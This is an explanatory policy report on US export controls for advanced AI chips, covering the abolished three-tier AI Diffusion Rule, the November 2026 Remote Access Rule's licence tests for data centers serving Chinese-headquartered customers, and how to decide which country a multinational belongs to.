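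Under a similar procedure, Portugal would have known why it was in the middle tier and how it could move up. Evaluators could fairly easily measure the first criterion for the first tier by checking whether a country controls re-exports of chips, how often it inspects data centers and whether it prosecutes smugglers. The "ecosystem" criterion is much closer to a judgment about foreign policy, and scoring it would probably only hide that.

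Published criteria have drawbacks too. An evaluation takes more than a year, and the next may be several years away, whereas smugglers can move to a new country in weeks. Criteria also don't keep politics out of the decisions. The Task Force suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 but did not put it on either list at the time, although Ukraine had asked it to. BIS's approach at least let the government act quickly on information it could not publish.

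### Arguments for and against three tiers

Heim (2025) asks in the subtitle of *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, which the research organization RAND published the day after the White House announced the rule, whether export controls can create a US-led global AI ecosystem. Supporters of the tiers thought they could. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Closing Window to Win* argues that the operator approvals would have kept American and allied firms the preferred builders of data centers. The approvals would also have given middle-tier firms a reason to reduce their reliance on Chinese suppliers, because an operator had to show that it did not depend on Chinese AI chips or advanced networking equipment.

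CSIS gives a more practical argument for the design. The United States cannot police every data center in the world, so it limits the total number of chips outside trusted countries, which leaves fewer that could leak to China. The remaining large orders go to operators that report to BIS and that auditors can inspect. Sending large orders to these operators matters more for customer verification than the country list, because a renter in Malaysia would more often have dealt with a large provider that knew its customers and could lose a valuable approval.

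Commercial pressure would have pushed in the same direction. Large data centers depend on borrowed money, so their owners cannot leave them half empty for months while BIS considers an application. CSIS expected many owners in the middle tier to lease their buildings to big American cloud companies with universal approval instead. Some middle-tier countries would have gained from the rule. Buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia had previously needed a licence for any advanced chip, and they would now have had the small-order allowance.

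CSIS expected the rule to hit Malaysia harder than any other country. Using figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis, it reports that Malaysia's data center capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027. According to the same figures, ByteDance would be leasing 628 megawatts there by 2027. If the aim was to keep Chinese companies from renting large amounts of computing power abroad, it made sense to restrict Malaysia. But a limit on all chips for Malaysia would also have restricted every Malaysian company that wanted to build a large cluster for itself.

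CSIS's main objection was that keeping middle-tier countries a generation behind would, in the long run, give them a reason to look for chips that the United States does not control. CSIS did not expect China to fill the gap soon, because Huawei's chips were one to two generations behind NVIDIA's and in short supply. It worried instead that richer middle-tier countries would slowly build a modest alternative together. The exemption for published weights would also have encouraged them to rely on open models, a field in which China was strong.

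This is a forecast about what dozens of governments would have done over many years, and it depends heavily on how fast Chinese chips improve. In the same paper, CSIS also forecast that the Trump administration would more likely than not keep and expand the rule. The rule itself produced little data that could settle the argument. BIS's public dashboard for tracking each country's use of its allocation is marked as last updated on 15 January 2025, the day the rule was officially published.

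### From non-enforcement to rescission

On 8 May 2025, a week before companies had to comply, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that the Trump administration intended to repeal the rule but had reportedly not made a final decision. BIS announced its decision on 13 May.

BIS objected to the rule because of its burden on business and its effect on diplomacy. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes BIS calling the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and likely to hold back American innovation. BIS also said that the rule harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status", according to Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and export risks. The complaint about complexity is plausible, since the rule had three tiers, several licence exceptions, two kinds of operator approval and quarterly limits, but a simpler rule could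 still have had tiers. The diplomatic objection applies to the tiers themselves, because any public ranking places some countries below others.

The rule remained in effect after the announcement. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) explains that BIS still had to publish a formal notice. That notice took another 18 months. According to the law firm Pillsbury, companies had to decide for themselves how much risk to take with a rule that was in force but unenforced. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the press release counted as a rule. If it did, Commerce would have had to submit it to Congress.

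The long delay also made the controls on China less clear. The Diffusion Rule had narrowed the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad to weaker chips, since its new worldwide requirement covered the strongest ones. Once BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, it was no longer clear that a Chinese subsidiary in, say, Singapore needed a licence for the strongest chips. This ambiguity, which Crowell & Moring attribute to the rollback of the Diffusion Rule, lasted until BIS issued guidance in May 2026.

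BIS first planned to rescind only "portions" of the rule, according to the government's spring 2025 regulatory agenda. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), a blog post, connects that plan with a final rule that BIS sent to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew on 13 March. BIS eventually made the rescission formal in the Remote Access Rule, which deals much more directly with who is renting the chips.

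## How the November 2026 rule targets customers from arms-embargoed countries

The Remote Access Rule abolishes the three tiers and separates companies from the arms-embargoed group or Macau (called restricted companies below) from all other cloud customers. If a data center abroad rents enough computing power to restricted companies, its supplier needs a licence to send it advanced chips. The rule formally treats companies from Haiti and China the same, though few Haitian companies are likely to rent as many as 758 H100s.

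BIS did this mainly through section 744.24, a new provision of its export regulations. It also announced a broad reading of an older provision, section 744.23, and added licences for chips going to the diversion-risk countries.

### When a data center's chips need a licence

Under section 744.24, a company that exports, reexports or transfers goods needs a licence if:

- the goods are advanced AI chips, servers or other computers that contain them, or related software and technology;
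- the company knows that they are going to a data center outside the United States;
- the data center provides, or will provide, access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP; and
- this access is "to or for" companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in the arms-embargoed group or Macau.

The provision applies equally to data centers in Germany and Malaysia. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that it also has no exception for data centers that American companies operate abroad. Sellers cannot avoid the provision by putting the chips into a foreign-made server. US export rules often exempt foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts, but that exemption does not apply here if the seller knows of the prohibited use.

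BIS decides applications case by case, so it may let a Chinese company rent more than the threshold. It can also write to a company to require a licence for particular goods if it sees an unacceptable risk.

The threshold is fairly low. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that five of NVIDIA's GB200 racks, each with 72 chips, or four of the newer GB300 racks are enough to exceed it. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a middle-tier company buy more than twice the threshold amount of computing power every year without a licence, though that limit counted purchases, while the new one counts the capacity that restricted companies can use.

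A Chinese company can do useful work below the threshold but would struggle to train one of the largest models. If 757 H100s each sustained 400 trillion operations a second, the rate assumed earlier, they would do about 10^25 operations in a year and need more than ten years to reach 10^26, the level at which the Diffusion Rule's limits on training began.

### Linked sites and indirect customers

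BIS adds up computing power at a single data center or across "linked data centers". Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that sites are linked if they share resources, balance workloads or replicate data as a unified whole. A digital link is enough; otherwise, an operator could avoid the licence by moving half of a customer's chips to another building.

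This definition suits training large models, because chips that train the same model must exchange data constantly. A Chinese company that rents 700 H100s from each of five unconnected providers stays below the threshold at each one, but it cannot easily use all 3,500 chips to train one model. It can still run five smaller projects or use the chips to run a finished model, since running a model requires much less communication between sites. If the customer connected the machines itself, the sites might count as linked without any of the providers knowing.

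It is less clear how to count access by several restricted companies at one site. WilmerHale writes that BIS counts the access that "companies" within the rule's scope receive, which suggests adding their access together. Katten advises operators to track computing power for each customer group. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s in the same building, only the combined count exceeds the threshold. A cautious operator would use the combined count.

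The words "to or for" extend the rule to some customers without a Chinese owner. According to Holland & Knight, BIS says the requirement covers a customer from outside the restricted countries that trains models for a restricted company, takes part in training them or provides models to it. A Japanese laboratory that rents 1,000 H100s in Osaka and supplies its model to a company in Beijing could therefore trigger the requirement. Checking only the laboratory's headquarters would not reveal this, so the data center has to ask what the laboratory does with its models. It is unclear whether BIS would count all 1,000 chips or only the share used for the company in Beijing.

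### The threshold and the 50% test

Section 744.23, a 2023 BIS control, applies to advanced chips exported "for an entity" that is from one of the restricted countries. BIS interprets this as covering chips for any data center where such a company remotely uses more than 50% of the computing power. A customer can exceed this share while staying well below 12 million TPP, or exceed 12 million TPP while staying well below this share.

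Suppose a company with a Chinese parent rents 400 H100s at each of two linked sites. At 15,832 TPP per chip, its access totals 800 × 15,832 = 12,665,600 TPP, so chips for those data centers need a licence under section 744.24. If the sites were not linked, each would provide only 6,332,800 TPP and the new control would not apply.

Now suppose the company rents 510 of the 1,000 H100s at a single site. This gives it 510 × 15,832 = 8,074,320 TPP, about two-thirds of the threshold. But it has 51% of the site's computing power, so on BIS's reading the data center's chips need a licence under section 744.23.

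The table gives these and two further cases. Each site has 1,000 H100s and no other restricted customers.

| H100s rented by the Chinese-owned company | TPP | Share of computing power | Licence under 744.24? | Licence under 744.23, as BIS reads it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 at each of two linked sites | 12.67 million | 40% | Yes | No |
| 400 at each of two unlinked sites | 6.33 million per site | 40% | No | No |
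| 510 at one site | 8.07 million | 51% | No | Yes |
| 490 at one site | 7.76 million | 49% | No | No |
| 900 at one site | 14.25 million | 90% | Yes | Yes |

The 50% test makes some sense as a way to tell whom a data center was built for. If one Chinese company uses nearly all of a data center, the owner probably bought the chips with that company in mind. But the test works poorly as a limit on computing power. The operator in the second example could pass by adding 20 chips for other customers, which would lower the Chinese company's share to exactly 50% without reducing the number of chips it uses. A company that rents 51 chips in a data center of 100 would fail, even though those 51 chips total less than a million TPP.

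Failing the 50% test could also have harsher consequences than exceeding the threshold. Katten reports that BIS reviews applications under the new control case by case, but that it generally presumes denial for direct sales to restricted companies. If BIS treats chips that fail the 50% test like direct sales, the customer with 510 chips would face a stricter review than the one with 800.

### Two layers of checking

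A chip seller usually does not know who rents from a data center, and the data center may not know who owns its customers. Section 744.24 therefore requires the seller to obtain evidence of the data center's own checks.

If a data center near Frankfurt orders 1,000 H100s from a Taiwanese server maker, the server maker must, before shipping, get enough information about the data center's customer checks to show BIS that it had no knowledge of a prohibited use. The data center must find out whether restricted persons directly or indirectly own or control any of its customers. National Law Review reports that BIS included ownership to stop companies from avoiding the rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs". The ownership wording is broader than the headquarters test in the licence requirement, which makes some multinationals hard to classify.

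If the data center does not answer, the presumption of knowledge applies unless the server maker resolves the problem before shipping, perhaps by getting the missing information from the customer. Even a data center with nothing to hide may have promised its customers confidentiality, and would then have to choose between keeping that promise and getting its chips.

This arrangement gives BIS influence over data centers that it would struggle to inspect. An operator in Frankfurt that might ignore a letter from BIS would find it harder to ignore a supplier that refuses to ship. But the server maker wants to make the sale and the data center wants to keep its customer, so both have a reason to accept a reassuring answer. If the data center gives the seller a convincing false answer, the seller may have no "knowledge" in the legal sense, although the data center might.

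BIS expects "sufficient information" but leaves much of the method to the companies. The 2024 proposed rule, by contrast, listed the information that a provider would have had to collect from every foreign customer. Katten advises data centers to screen owners, obtain statements about what customers will use the chips for, and ban resale in their contracts. It also recommends reserving the right to audit a customer and end its access. Large dedicated clusters and resellers that will not identify their clients need particular attention.

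Companies also have to use the current list of countries. Katten's list of 24 includes Cambodia, which BIS removed from the arms-embargoed group in February 2026. A data center that relied on Katten's list would investigate Cambodian customers unnecessarily.

Most ordinary customers should notice little beyond a question about ownership. A German student renting one chip, for example, is extremely unlikely to push a data center above 12 million TPP.

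### When customers change after delivery

A data center might buy chips for its European customers and lease them to a Chinese company a year later. The chips don't move, but BIS treats the change to a prohibited use as a transfer within the country, which needs a licence. According to WilmerHale, the duty to get one falls on anyone who possesses the hardware or is responsible for it, including an operator that had no part in importing it.

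Sellers that ship without a licence must notify buyers that a later change to a restricted use needs BIS's authorization and that buyers must follow BIS's guidance on knowing their customers, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. After the sale, BIS does not seem to get a regular list of customers like the one the Diffusion Rule would have required from national operators every six months. BIS relies largely on the operator to notice that a customer has grown or changed owners, and to apply for a licence.

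Data centers that already served restricted companies when BIS published the rule have 90 days from its effective date to obtain a licence if they want to continue. This applies to data centers that provide a "significant" amount of computing power, but BIS does not define "significant". A&O Shearman thinks it is reasonable to expect that anything above 12 million TPP counts. An operator that continues without a licence risks restrictions on its future chip supplies. For a company with no assets in the United States, that could be a bigger threat than a fine.

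The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, when it was published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Existing services therefore have 90 days, until 17 February 2027. Some news reports give the wrong start date. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* and Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) confuse this period with the start of the rule and say that it takes effect in 90 days. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) says that it took effect on 16 November, when BIS released the text. Shipments already on their way on 19 November could go ahead under the old rules if they arrived within 30 days, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

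### The exception for recommender systems

A restricted company can rent more than 12 million TPP without triggering the licence requirement if it uses the computing power only for a "commercial recommender system". Online shops and social media companies use this kind of software to rank, filter or suggest products or content based on information such as a user's past behavior. The supplier must tell BIS who the customer is, how much computing power it gets and what checks the supplier carried out.

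The rule makes an exception for recommendation systems, presumably because BIS sees little danger in a system that chooses the next video. The exception could be valuable to ByteDance, whose TikTok app depends on recommendations. To qualify, a system must be exclusively designed and used for recommendations, and it loses the exception if it generates text, images, audio, video or software. A company that also trained a chatbot on the same chips would not qualify. The data center's operator would have trouble noticing, since providers usually do not read their customers' code and both jobs can keep the chips busy.

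The document is also inconsistent about this exception. Katten note that the regulation exempts these systems, while the preamble allows data centers to continue serving them for only 90 days without a licence. A regulation's text normally counts for more than its preamble, but Katten advise companies to confirm that the exception is available before relying on it.

### Licences that depend on where the chips go

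The rule separately requires a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to Malaysia, Singapore and the other three diversion-risk countries, regardless of who will use them. This applies even to a single server, with a few narrow exceptions.

BIS reviews these applications case by case. It considers US national security and foreign policy, how well the country's export controls work, and how closely the country cooperates with BIS on enforcement. A Malaysian buyer's chances depend partly on what its government does. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond by restricting imports or blacklisting companies.

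Recipients are exempt if they or their ultimate parent are headquartered in the United States and the exporter files monthly reports, due on the first business day of the following month. Each report must list the parties and their ultimate parents, any further end users, the destination, the product, its total processing performance (TPP), the quantity and the date. BIS learns from these reports where the chips went, but not who will rent them a year later.

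| | Duties that follow the customer | Duties that follow the destination |
|---|---|---|
| Where they apply | Any data center outside the United States | The five diversion-risk countries |
| Amount of computing power | More than 12 million TPP, or more than half of a data center | No TPP threshold |
| American-owned data center | Still needs a licence | Exempt if the exporter reports monthly |
| What the seller must find out | Who rents the chips, and for whom | Where the chips are going, and who owns the recipient |

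The position of the United Arab Emirates is less clear. Holland & Knight list a new licence requirement for chips going there, with an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved companies. A&O Shearman link the requirement to a separate July 2026 rule, "Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates", and say that BIS presumes approval. A&O Shearman's account seems to fit better, because the Remote Access Rule ended the Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement and went back to a shorter list of countries, on which the Emirates remain to the extent that the July rule requires a licence. On this reading, the Emirates are treated more favourably than the diversion-risk countries, whose buyers get no presumption of approval.

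### Nvidia's 51% condition

Nvidia reportedly set its own limit on Chinese customers before BIS published the rule. The Financial Times reported that the company had told data center operators to do at least 51% of their business with customers from outside China. According to TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure*, sales staff and regional managers passed on the condition verbally during the summer. It applies worldwide but only to future contracts. Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure* says that the Financial Times had five sources and that Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* notes that the condition does not seem to appear in any official document.

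Nvidia's reported limit resembles the 50% test in section 744.23, but the two can give different results. BIS looks at one primary user's share of a data center's computing power. Nvidia reportedly looks at all Chinese customers together, and the reports disagree about whether it counts their share of revenue or of services. If it counts revenue, an operator's only Chinese customer could get a bulk discount and use 55% of the computing power while providing 45% of the revenue. The operator would then meet Nvidia's condition but fail BIS's test.

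A large data center can also meet the condition but exceed the 12 million TPP threshold. An operator with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,000 to Chinese companies and still do 60% of its business elsewhere. Those 4,000 chips have an aggregate TPP of 63 million, more than five times the threshold.

Even so, operators take the condition seriously. TechRadar quotes a representative of a cloud provider in Singapore as saying that strict enforcement would "definitely hurt business", because it had become hard to find enough international customers outside America. Nvidia has also cut the number of Asian companies that may buy its AI chips by more than half this year. A private condition like this can work faster than a regulation, but Nvidia can drop it just as quickly, and operators have no formal way to challenge it.

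### Does BIS have the authority?

US export law lets BIS control goods, software and technology when someone sends them abroad or transfers them there. Renting out computing power is a service, and BIS used to say that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR" (its export regulations) because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. Cloud companies have relied on this understanding for nearly twenty years, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026).

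The Remote Access Security Act would settle the question by letting BIS regulate remote access as well as exports and transfers. According to The Korea Times, the bill's sponsor, Representative Michael Lawler, told Congress that physical export controls did not apply to remote access. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026. Two Republican and two Democratic senators sponsored a Senate version, but the bill has not become law.

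WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed a change in the law. BIS then issued the rule without one. This weakens BIS's position, although agencies also support bills that would only remove doubt about a power they already claim. BIS's announcement describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that agencies disagreed over whether to issue it.

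BIS's authority looks strongest over new shipments, because the licence applies to exported chips and BIS already restricts exports based on who will use the goods and for what. A seller that knows its chips will serve a Chinese company faces a familiar kind of restriction, even if the chips stay in Frankfurt.

Chips that a data center already owns are a harder case. An operator that leases them to a different customer is providing a service with machines that don't move, which is close to what BIS's earlier advice called unregulated. BIS argues that the use of the chips has changed and that this change is a transfer. If a court accepted that argument, BIS could control a good deal of cloud computing without new legislation. The legal basis for the 90-day deadline for existing services is even weaker, because the operator may not have changed anything. WilmerHale points out that the rule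 does not identify which specific prohibition these licences would exempt an operator from.

BIS also argues that part of the restriction is not new, because the 2023 control "is not, and has never been limited" to chips delivered to restricted companies or used by them directly. The phrase "for an entity" can be read that broadly. If an operator buys 1,000 chips because a Chinese company has promised to rent 900 of them, the operator is in some sense buying them for that company.

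The history makes this reading less convincing. National Law Review observes that the 2023 rule did not expressly mention renting, and it mocks the idea that the ban had been there unnoticed all along. In January 2026, Crowell & Moring still wrote that BIS did not consider cloud services to be exports. The 50% test would have greatly interested cloud companies, and BIS could have spelled it out in 2023.

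Companies that rented out most of a data center to a Chinese customer between 2023 and 2026 may have violated the older requirement. BIS says that companies in violation "should submit a voluntary self disclosure". A company that discloses gives the government evidence of conduct that may not have been a violation, but staying silent risks an investigation later. Katten recommends talking to a lawyer before disclosing anything.

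Congress could still give BIS clearer authority. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push by members of both parties for stricter chip controls in the year-end defense bill. If the Remote Access Security Act does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, when Democrats will control both chambers.

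## Deciding which country a multinational belongs to

A multinational can have ties to several countries, and rules differ on which one counts. BIS goes by headquarters. The Treasury and Justice departments rely largely on ownership, as does Anthropic, an AI developer that stopped serving majority Chinese-owned companies in 2025. The same customer can therefore be Chinese under one rule and Singaporean under another.

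### Six tests and the evidence they need

The cheapest test is the place of incorporation. It needs only a registration certificate, which even a newly formed front company has.

A billing address is weaker evidence, because the customer chooses it. A large group may pay the bills of all its Asian offices from one account in Hong Kong. Legal 500 calls a Singapore address "only the beginning of the analysis". Payment from a bank in the stated country helps a little, since the bank should have checked the account holder.

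To find a company's headquarters, the provider has to learn where the company's senior managers work. Annual reports, tax filings and directors' addresses can help. A headquarters is harder to fake than a registration, because executives and their staff have to live somewhere. But if a company's managers work in three cities, it may have no obvious headquarters.

Finding the headquarters of the ultimate parent takes more work. The provider has to trace ownership up to a company that no other company controls, then find out where that company's managers work. Each step may require a shareholder register or group accounts from another country. Holland & Knight (2026) advise chip sellers to investigate both the corporate structure and the headquarters' location, since either alone can be misleading.

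A test based on share of ownership needs similar records, plus a rule for counting indirect stakes. BIS acknowledges in a rule on affiliates of restricted companies (Federal Register, 2025) that researching ownership can take more time and money than looking up a name, especially if a restricted owner is privately held.

Control is hardest to establish when the investor who holds it owns less than a majority of the shares. Suppose a founder owns 20% of a company's shares and each of them carries ten votes, while all other shares carry one. The founder then has 200 of every 280 votes, or 71%. A shareholder register that lists only the number of shares would not show this. An investor can also gain control through a contract, a large loan or the right to appoint directors. The documents that set out these arrangements are usually private, so the provider has to ask the customer for them.

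### The headquarters test since 2023

The headquarters test in BIS (2023), published that October, affected both whether a chip sale needed a licence and how likely BIS was to grant it. BIS would presume approval for countries other than Macau and those under arms embargo, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in one of those places.

BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) cleared up the uncertainty that the AI Diffusion Rule had left about subsidiaries abroad. "Until further notice", it does not require genuine data center operators to stop using or servicing their chips.

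The guidance uses "headquartered" without defining it. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023) helps a little by referring to a company "located in China but headquartered in the U.S." BIS evidently distinguishes between where a company operates and where it has its headquarters. But that answer concerns equipment for chip factories and does not explain how to choose between several head offices.

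In *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* (2010), the US Supreme Court held that a company's main place of business is its "nerve center", where its officers direct and coordinate its activities. An office used only for board meetings does not qualify, so under this test, holding board meetings in Singapore would not make a company Singaporean. The case was about which courts could hear a lawsuit, so it does not settle what BIS means by headquarters, but its test would be a sensible starting point.

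### Seven customers

The table applies the six tests to seven companies. The company that moved from Shanghai has a new parent company and real managers in Singapore, but its founders still live in Shanghai and own 55% of it. A German group and a Chinese group each own half of the joint venture, whose managers are in Munich. The Polish company pays its bills from its data center in Germany.

| Customer | Incorporated in | Billing address | Own headquarters | Ultimate parent's headquarters | Majority owner | Any Chinese ownership or control? |
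|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore subsidiary of a Shenzhen group | Singapore | Singapore | Singapore | China | Chinese | Yes |
| Cayman company run from Beijing | Cayman Islands | China | China | China (it has no parent) | None | Yes |
| Company that moved from Shanghai to Singapore | Singapore | Singapore | Singapore | Singapore | Chinese | Yes |
| German company with a 30% Chinese investor | Germany | Germany | Germany | Germany | German | Yes |
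| Shanghai subsidiary of a US group | China | China | China or United States | United States | American | No |
| Equal joint venture in Munich | Germany | Germany | Germany | Unclear | None (50% each) | Yes |
| Polish company with a data center in Germany | Poland | Germany | Poland | Poland | Polish | No |

Whether a test gives the wrong answer depends on what the test is for. For the chip rules, a reasonable purpose is to identify companies that would use the computing power for a restricted country, or whose managers that country's government could pressure into doing so.

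By that standard, incorporation, billing address and the customer's own headquarters all fail to identify the Singapore subsidiary of the Shenzhen group, while the ultimate-parent test identifies it. But Volvo Cars, which has its headquarters in Gothenburg and its shares listed in Stockholm, is mostly owned by Geely, a group based in Hangzhou, so a plain reading of the test gives the odd result that Volvo Cars is a Chinese company. Volvo Cars could still rent 757 H100s at a site without reaching the Remote Access Rule's threshold, which limits the harm if the classification is wrong.

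ByteDance shows why ownership is a poor substitute for headquarters. It is registered in the Cayman Islands and headquartered in Beijing, and it has said that global institutional investors own about 60% of it. A headquarters test would easily identify it as Chinese, but a test that looked only for majority Chinese ownership would miss it, even though it is one of the Chinese companies most likely to rent large numbers of chips.

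The company that moved to Singapore is the opposite case. Its headquarters are no longer in China, but its majority owners are, and the Chinese government may still influence them. Of the two tests, only majority ownership would classify the company as Chinese.

The German company is probably a false alarm if a German family owns the other 70%. If thousands of small shareholders own that 70%, the answer is less clear. When holders of only 55% of the shares vote at a meeting, an investor with 30% has more than half of the votes cast. A provider that knows only the investor's percentage therefore cannot tell whether the investor controls the company.

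The licence requirement covers a company if either it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a restricted country. The Shanghai subsidiary presumably has its head office in Shanghai, so on a literal reading it might count as Chinese. BIS's 2023 answer suggests that the American headquarters counts instead. If so, employees in Shanghai could rent 1,000 H100s in Tokyo without the rental counting towards the threshold, though they live under Chinese law and could copy the resulting model. This may be acceptable if BIS trusts the American parent to supervise them, but it is a weakness if the concern is pressure on individual employees.

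No company controls the Munich joint venture through its shares alone, so the venture might count as its own ultimate parent, which would make it German. If the shareholder agreement gives the Chinese group the deciding vote, the group looks more like a parent. Two joint ventures with the same shareholders and the same stakes could then be assigned to different countries.

Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a Polish company with no connection to China could not have ordered unlimited chips, even for a data center in a first-tier country, because its headquarters were in the middle tier. A German competitor could have ordered them for the same data center because Germany was in the first tier.

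A facility's location alone could qualify it to store model weights. The conditions reproduced by CustomsMobile, a website that copies US trade regulations, let an approved operator keep the weights of the largest closed models at any facility in a first-tier country, or at one in a middle-tier country if the facility's owner or operator was from a first-tier country. The Polish company's German building could therefore have stored these weights for an approved operator, but it could not have held an unlimited number of chips. German inspectors have the same powers over the building whoever owns it, so treating this company as a greater smuggling risk seems hard to justify.

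### The mismatch in the Remote Access Rule

The Remote Access Rule's note on customer checks covers ownership and control, although the licence requirement depends on where a company has its headquarters. According to Holland & Knight, the relevant owners include any person located in a restricted country and companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent there. The wording the firm quotes sets no minimum ownership share.

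Taken literally, this would cover an enormous number of companies. Two Chinese shareholders have held almost 20% of Mercedes-Benz, which is a German company under the headquarters test. A person in Shanghai with a hundred shares in a listed company is also a direct owner of part of it. Few large listed companies could rule out having such a shareholder, and their shareholders change every day.

The difference has at least two possible readings. On the narrow one, the question about ownership only helps sellers find companies with a Chinese parent. A server maker would learn that the German customer has a 30% Chinese investor, confirm that its headquarters and ultimate parent are German, keep a record and ship without a licence.

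Holland & Knight lean towards a broader reading, saying that the note appears to define "ultimate parent" by control as well as ownership. On this view, the seller would also have to find out whether the Chinese investor can direct the German company. If so, the investor could be the ultimate parent despite owning only 30%, and the customer's computing power would count towards the 12 million TPP threshold.

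The broader reading fits BIS's concern about spin-offs better, and it stops a group from escaping the rule by selling just enough shares to lose its majority. But under that reading, the seller must answer a difficult question about a company with which it has no contract. Neither reading makes every company with a Chinese shareholder a restricted company, because that would ignore the headquarters wording in the licence requirement.

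A data center that tells the seller too little may not get its chips, but it does not know how far it must trace ownership. BIS can hardly expect a list of every indirect shareholder. A practical check might be to record every owner above 25% and anyone with special voting or appointment rights, then ask the customer to certify that nobody else controls it. BIS could save companies a lot of work by saying whether this is enough.

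The rule also uses the headquarters test to exempt American recipients from the licence requirement for the diversion-risk countries. If the California subsidiary of a Shenzhen group orders chips for its own data center in Malaysia, its own headquarters would seem to qualify it for the exemption. But the seller still needs a licence, because the older licence requirement counts the subsidiary as Chinese based on its parent.

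### Companies that move or split

A company can move its headquarters gradually, so the date it changes country depends on the test used. Suppose an AI company in Shanghai creates a Singapore parent in March and moves its chief executive and finance team there in June. In December, 300 of its 400 engineers are still in Shanghai. The company became Singaporean in March if the test is where the parent is incorporated, and probably in June under the "nerve center" approach. If the test is where most employees work, it is still Chinese in December.

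If BIS accepts that the headquarters moved in June, the company could rent 1,000 H100s in Frankfurt without triggering the licence requirement for restricted customers, provided it does not use them for a restricted company. Singapore's listing as a diversion-risk country would not affect the Frankfurt rental.

A regulator could make such moves less attractive with a waiting period. For example, it could treat the company as Chinese for two more years, or until people outside China hold most of the voting rights. But some companies really do leave. Their founders emigrate, their investors change and they hire new staff. A waiting period would make leaving less attractive for them too, and the United States presumably wants talented engineers to leave China.

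Spin-offs raise a similar problem. Suppose a Chinese group puts its AI business into a new company headquartered in Singapore, then sells 55% to several unrelated investors. With the remaining 45%, the group may still be by far the largest shareholder, but a strict 50% ownership test would not cover the new company. The headquarters test would cover it only if the group's remaining influence makes the group its ultimate parent.

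The seller would at least learn of the 45% stake from the ownership question in the Remote Access Rule. The seller's next step is less clear, because a large Chinese shareholder is not necessarily a parent company. In its affiliates rule, BIS treats a significant minority stake or overlapping board membership as a red flag that calls for further checks. It would also help to know whether the group guarantees the new company's debts, supplies its staff or buys most of its output.

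The last of these could settle the matter without deciding the company's nationality. If the Singapore company uses its rented chips to train models for its former parent, the rule covers it through the words "to or for", even if the two companies have no shareholders in common.

### Ownership lines from 25% to 50%

The rules that use ownership differ in the percentage they set and in which owners they count. Depending on the rule, the owner may be any individual, a person under sanctions, a company on a government list or anyone from a listed country.

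| Rule or policy | Ownership line | Whose shares count | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 proposed rule for cloud providers | 25% or more | Each individual separately | Never took effect |
| Treasury sanctions | 50% or more | Sanctioned persons, added together | In force |
| Justice Department data-security rule | 50% or more | Countries of concern and persons tied to them, added together | In force |
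| BIS affiliates rule | 50% or more | Companies and persons on certain US lists, added together | Suspended |
| Anthropic's terms | More than 50% | Companies headquartered in unsupported regions | Applied since September 2025 |

The 25% ownership threshold in the 2024 proposed rule was meant to reveal who was behind a customer, not to restrict the customer. A low threshold makes sense for that purpose because naming an unimportant owner does little harm. It would cause trouble as a test of nationality, because four owners from different countries could each hold 25% of a company, giving it four nationalities. A threshold of "50% or more" would allow at most two nationalities, and "more than 50%" would allow at most one.

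The last two lines give different results for the Munich joint venture. A Chinese group with exactly 50% meets the "50% or more" line but not Anthropic's numerical line of more than 50%, although Anthropic's policy also refers more generally to ownership structures that put a company under control from an unsupported region. Section 744.23 of the chip rules also has a 50% test, but it measures a customer's share of a data center's computing power, not who owns the customer.

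Anthropic faces the same classification problem in selling access to AI models. In September 2025 it extended its restrictions to companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places such as China, wherever the customer operates. Combining ownership with headquarters works better than using ownership alone. A Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance would be covered because ByteDance is headquartered in Beijing, even though most of its investors are from outside China.

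The Justice Department also combines tests in a rule that took effect in April 2025 and restricts transfers of Americans' sensitive personal data to China and five other countries. Besides companies that meet the 50% line, the rule covers foreign companies organized under the law of one of those countries or with their principal place of business there. The Shanghai subsidiary of an American group therefore counts as Chinese under the data rule, even if BIS treats it as American under the chip rules. Both answers are defensible, because the data rule is meant to address what Chinese law can force a local company to hand over, whoever its parent is.

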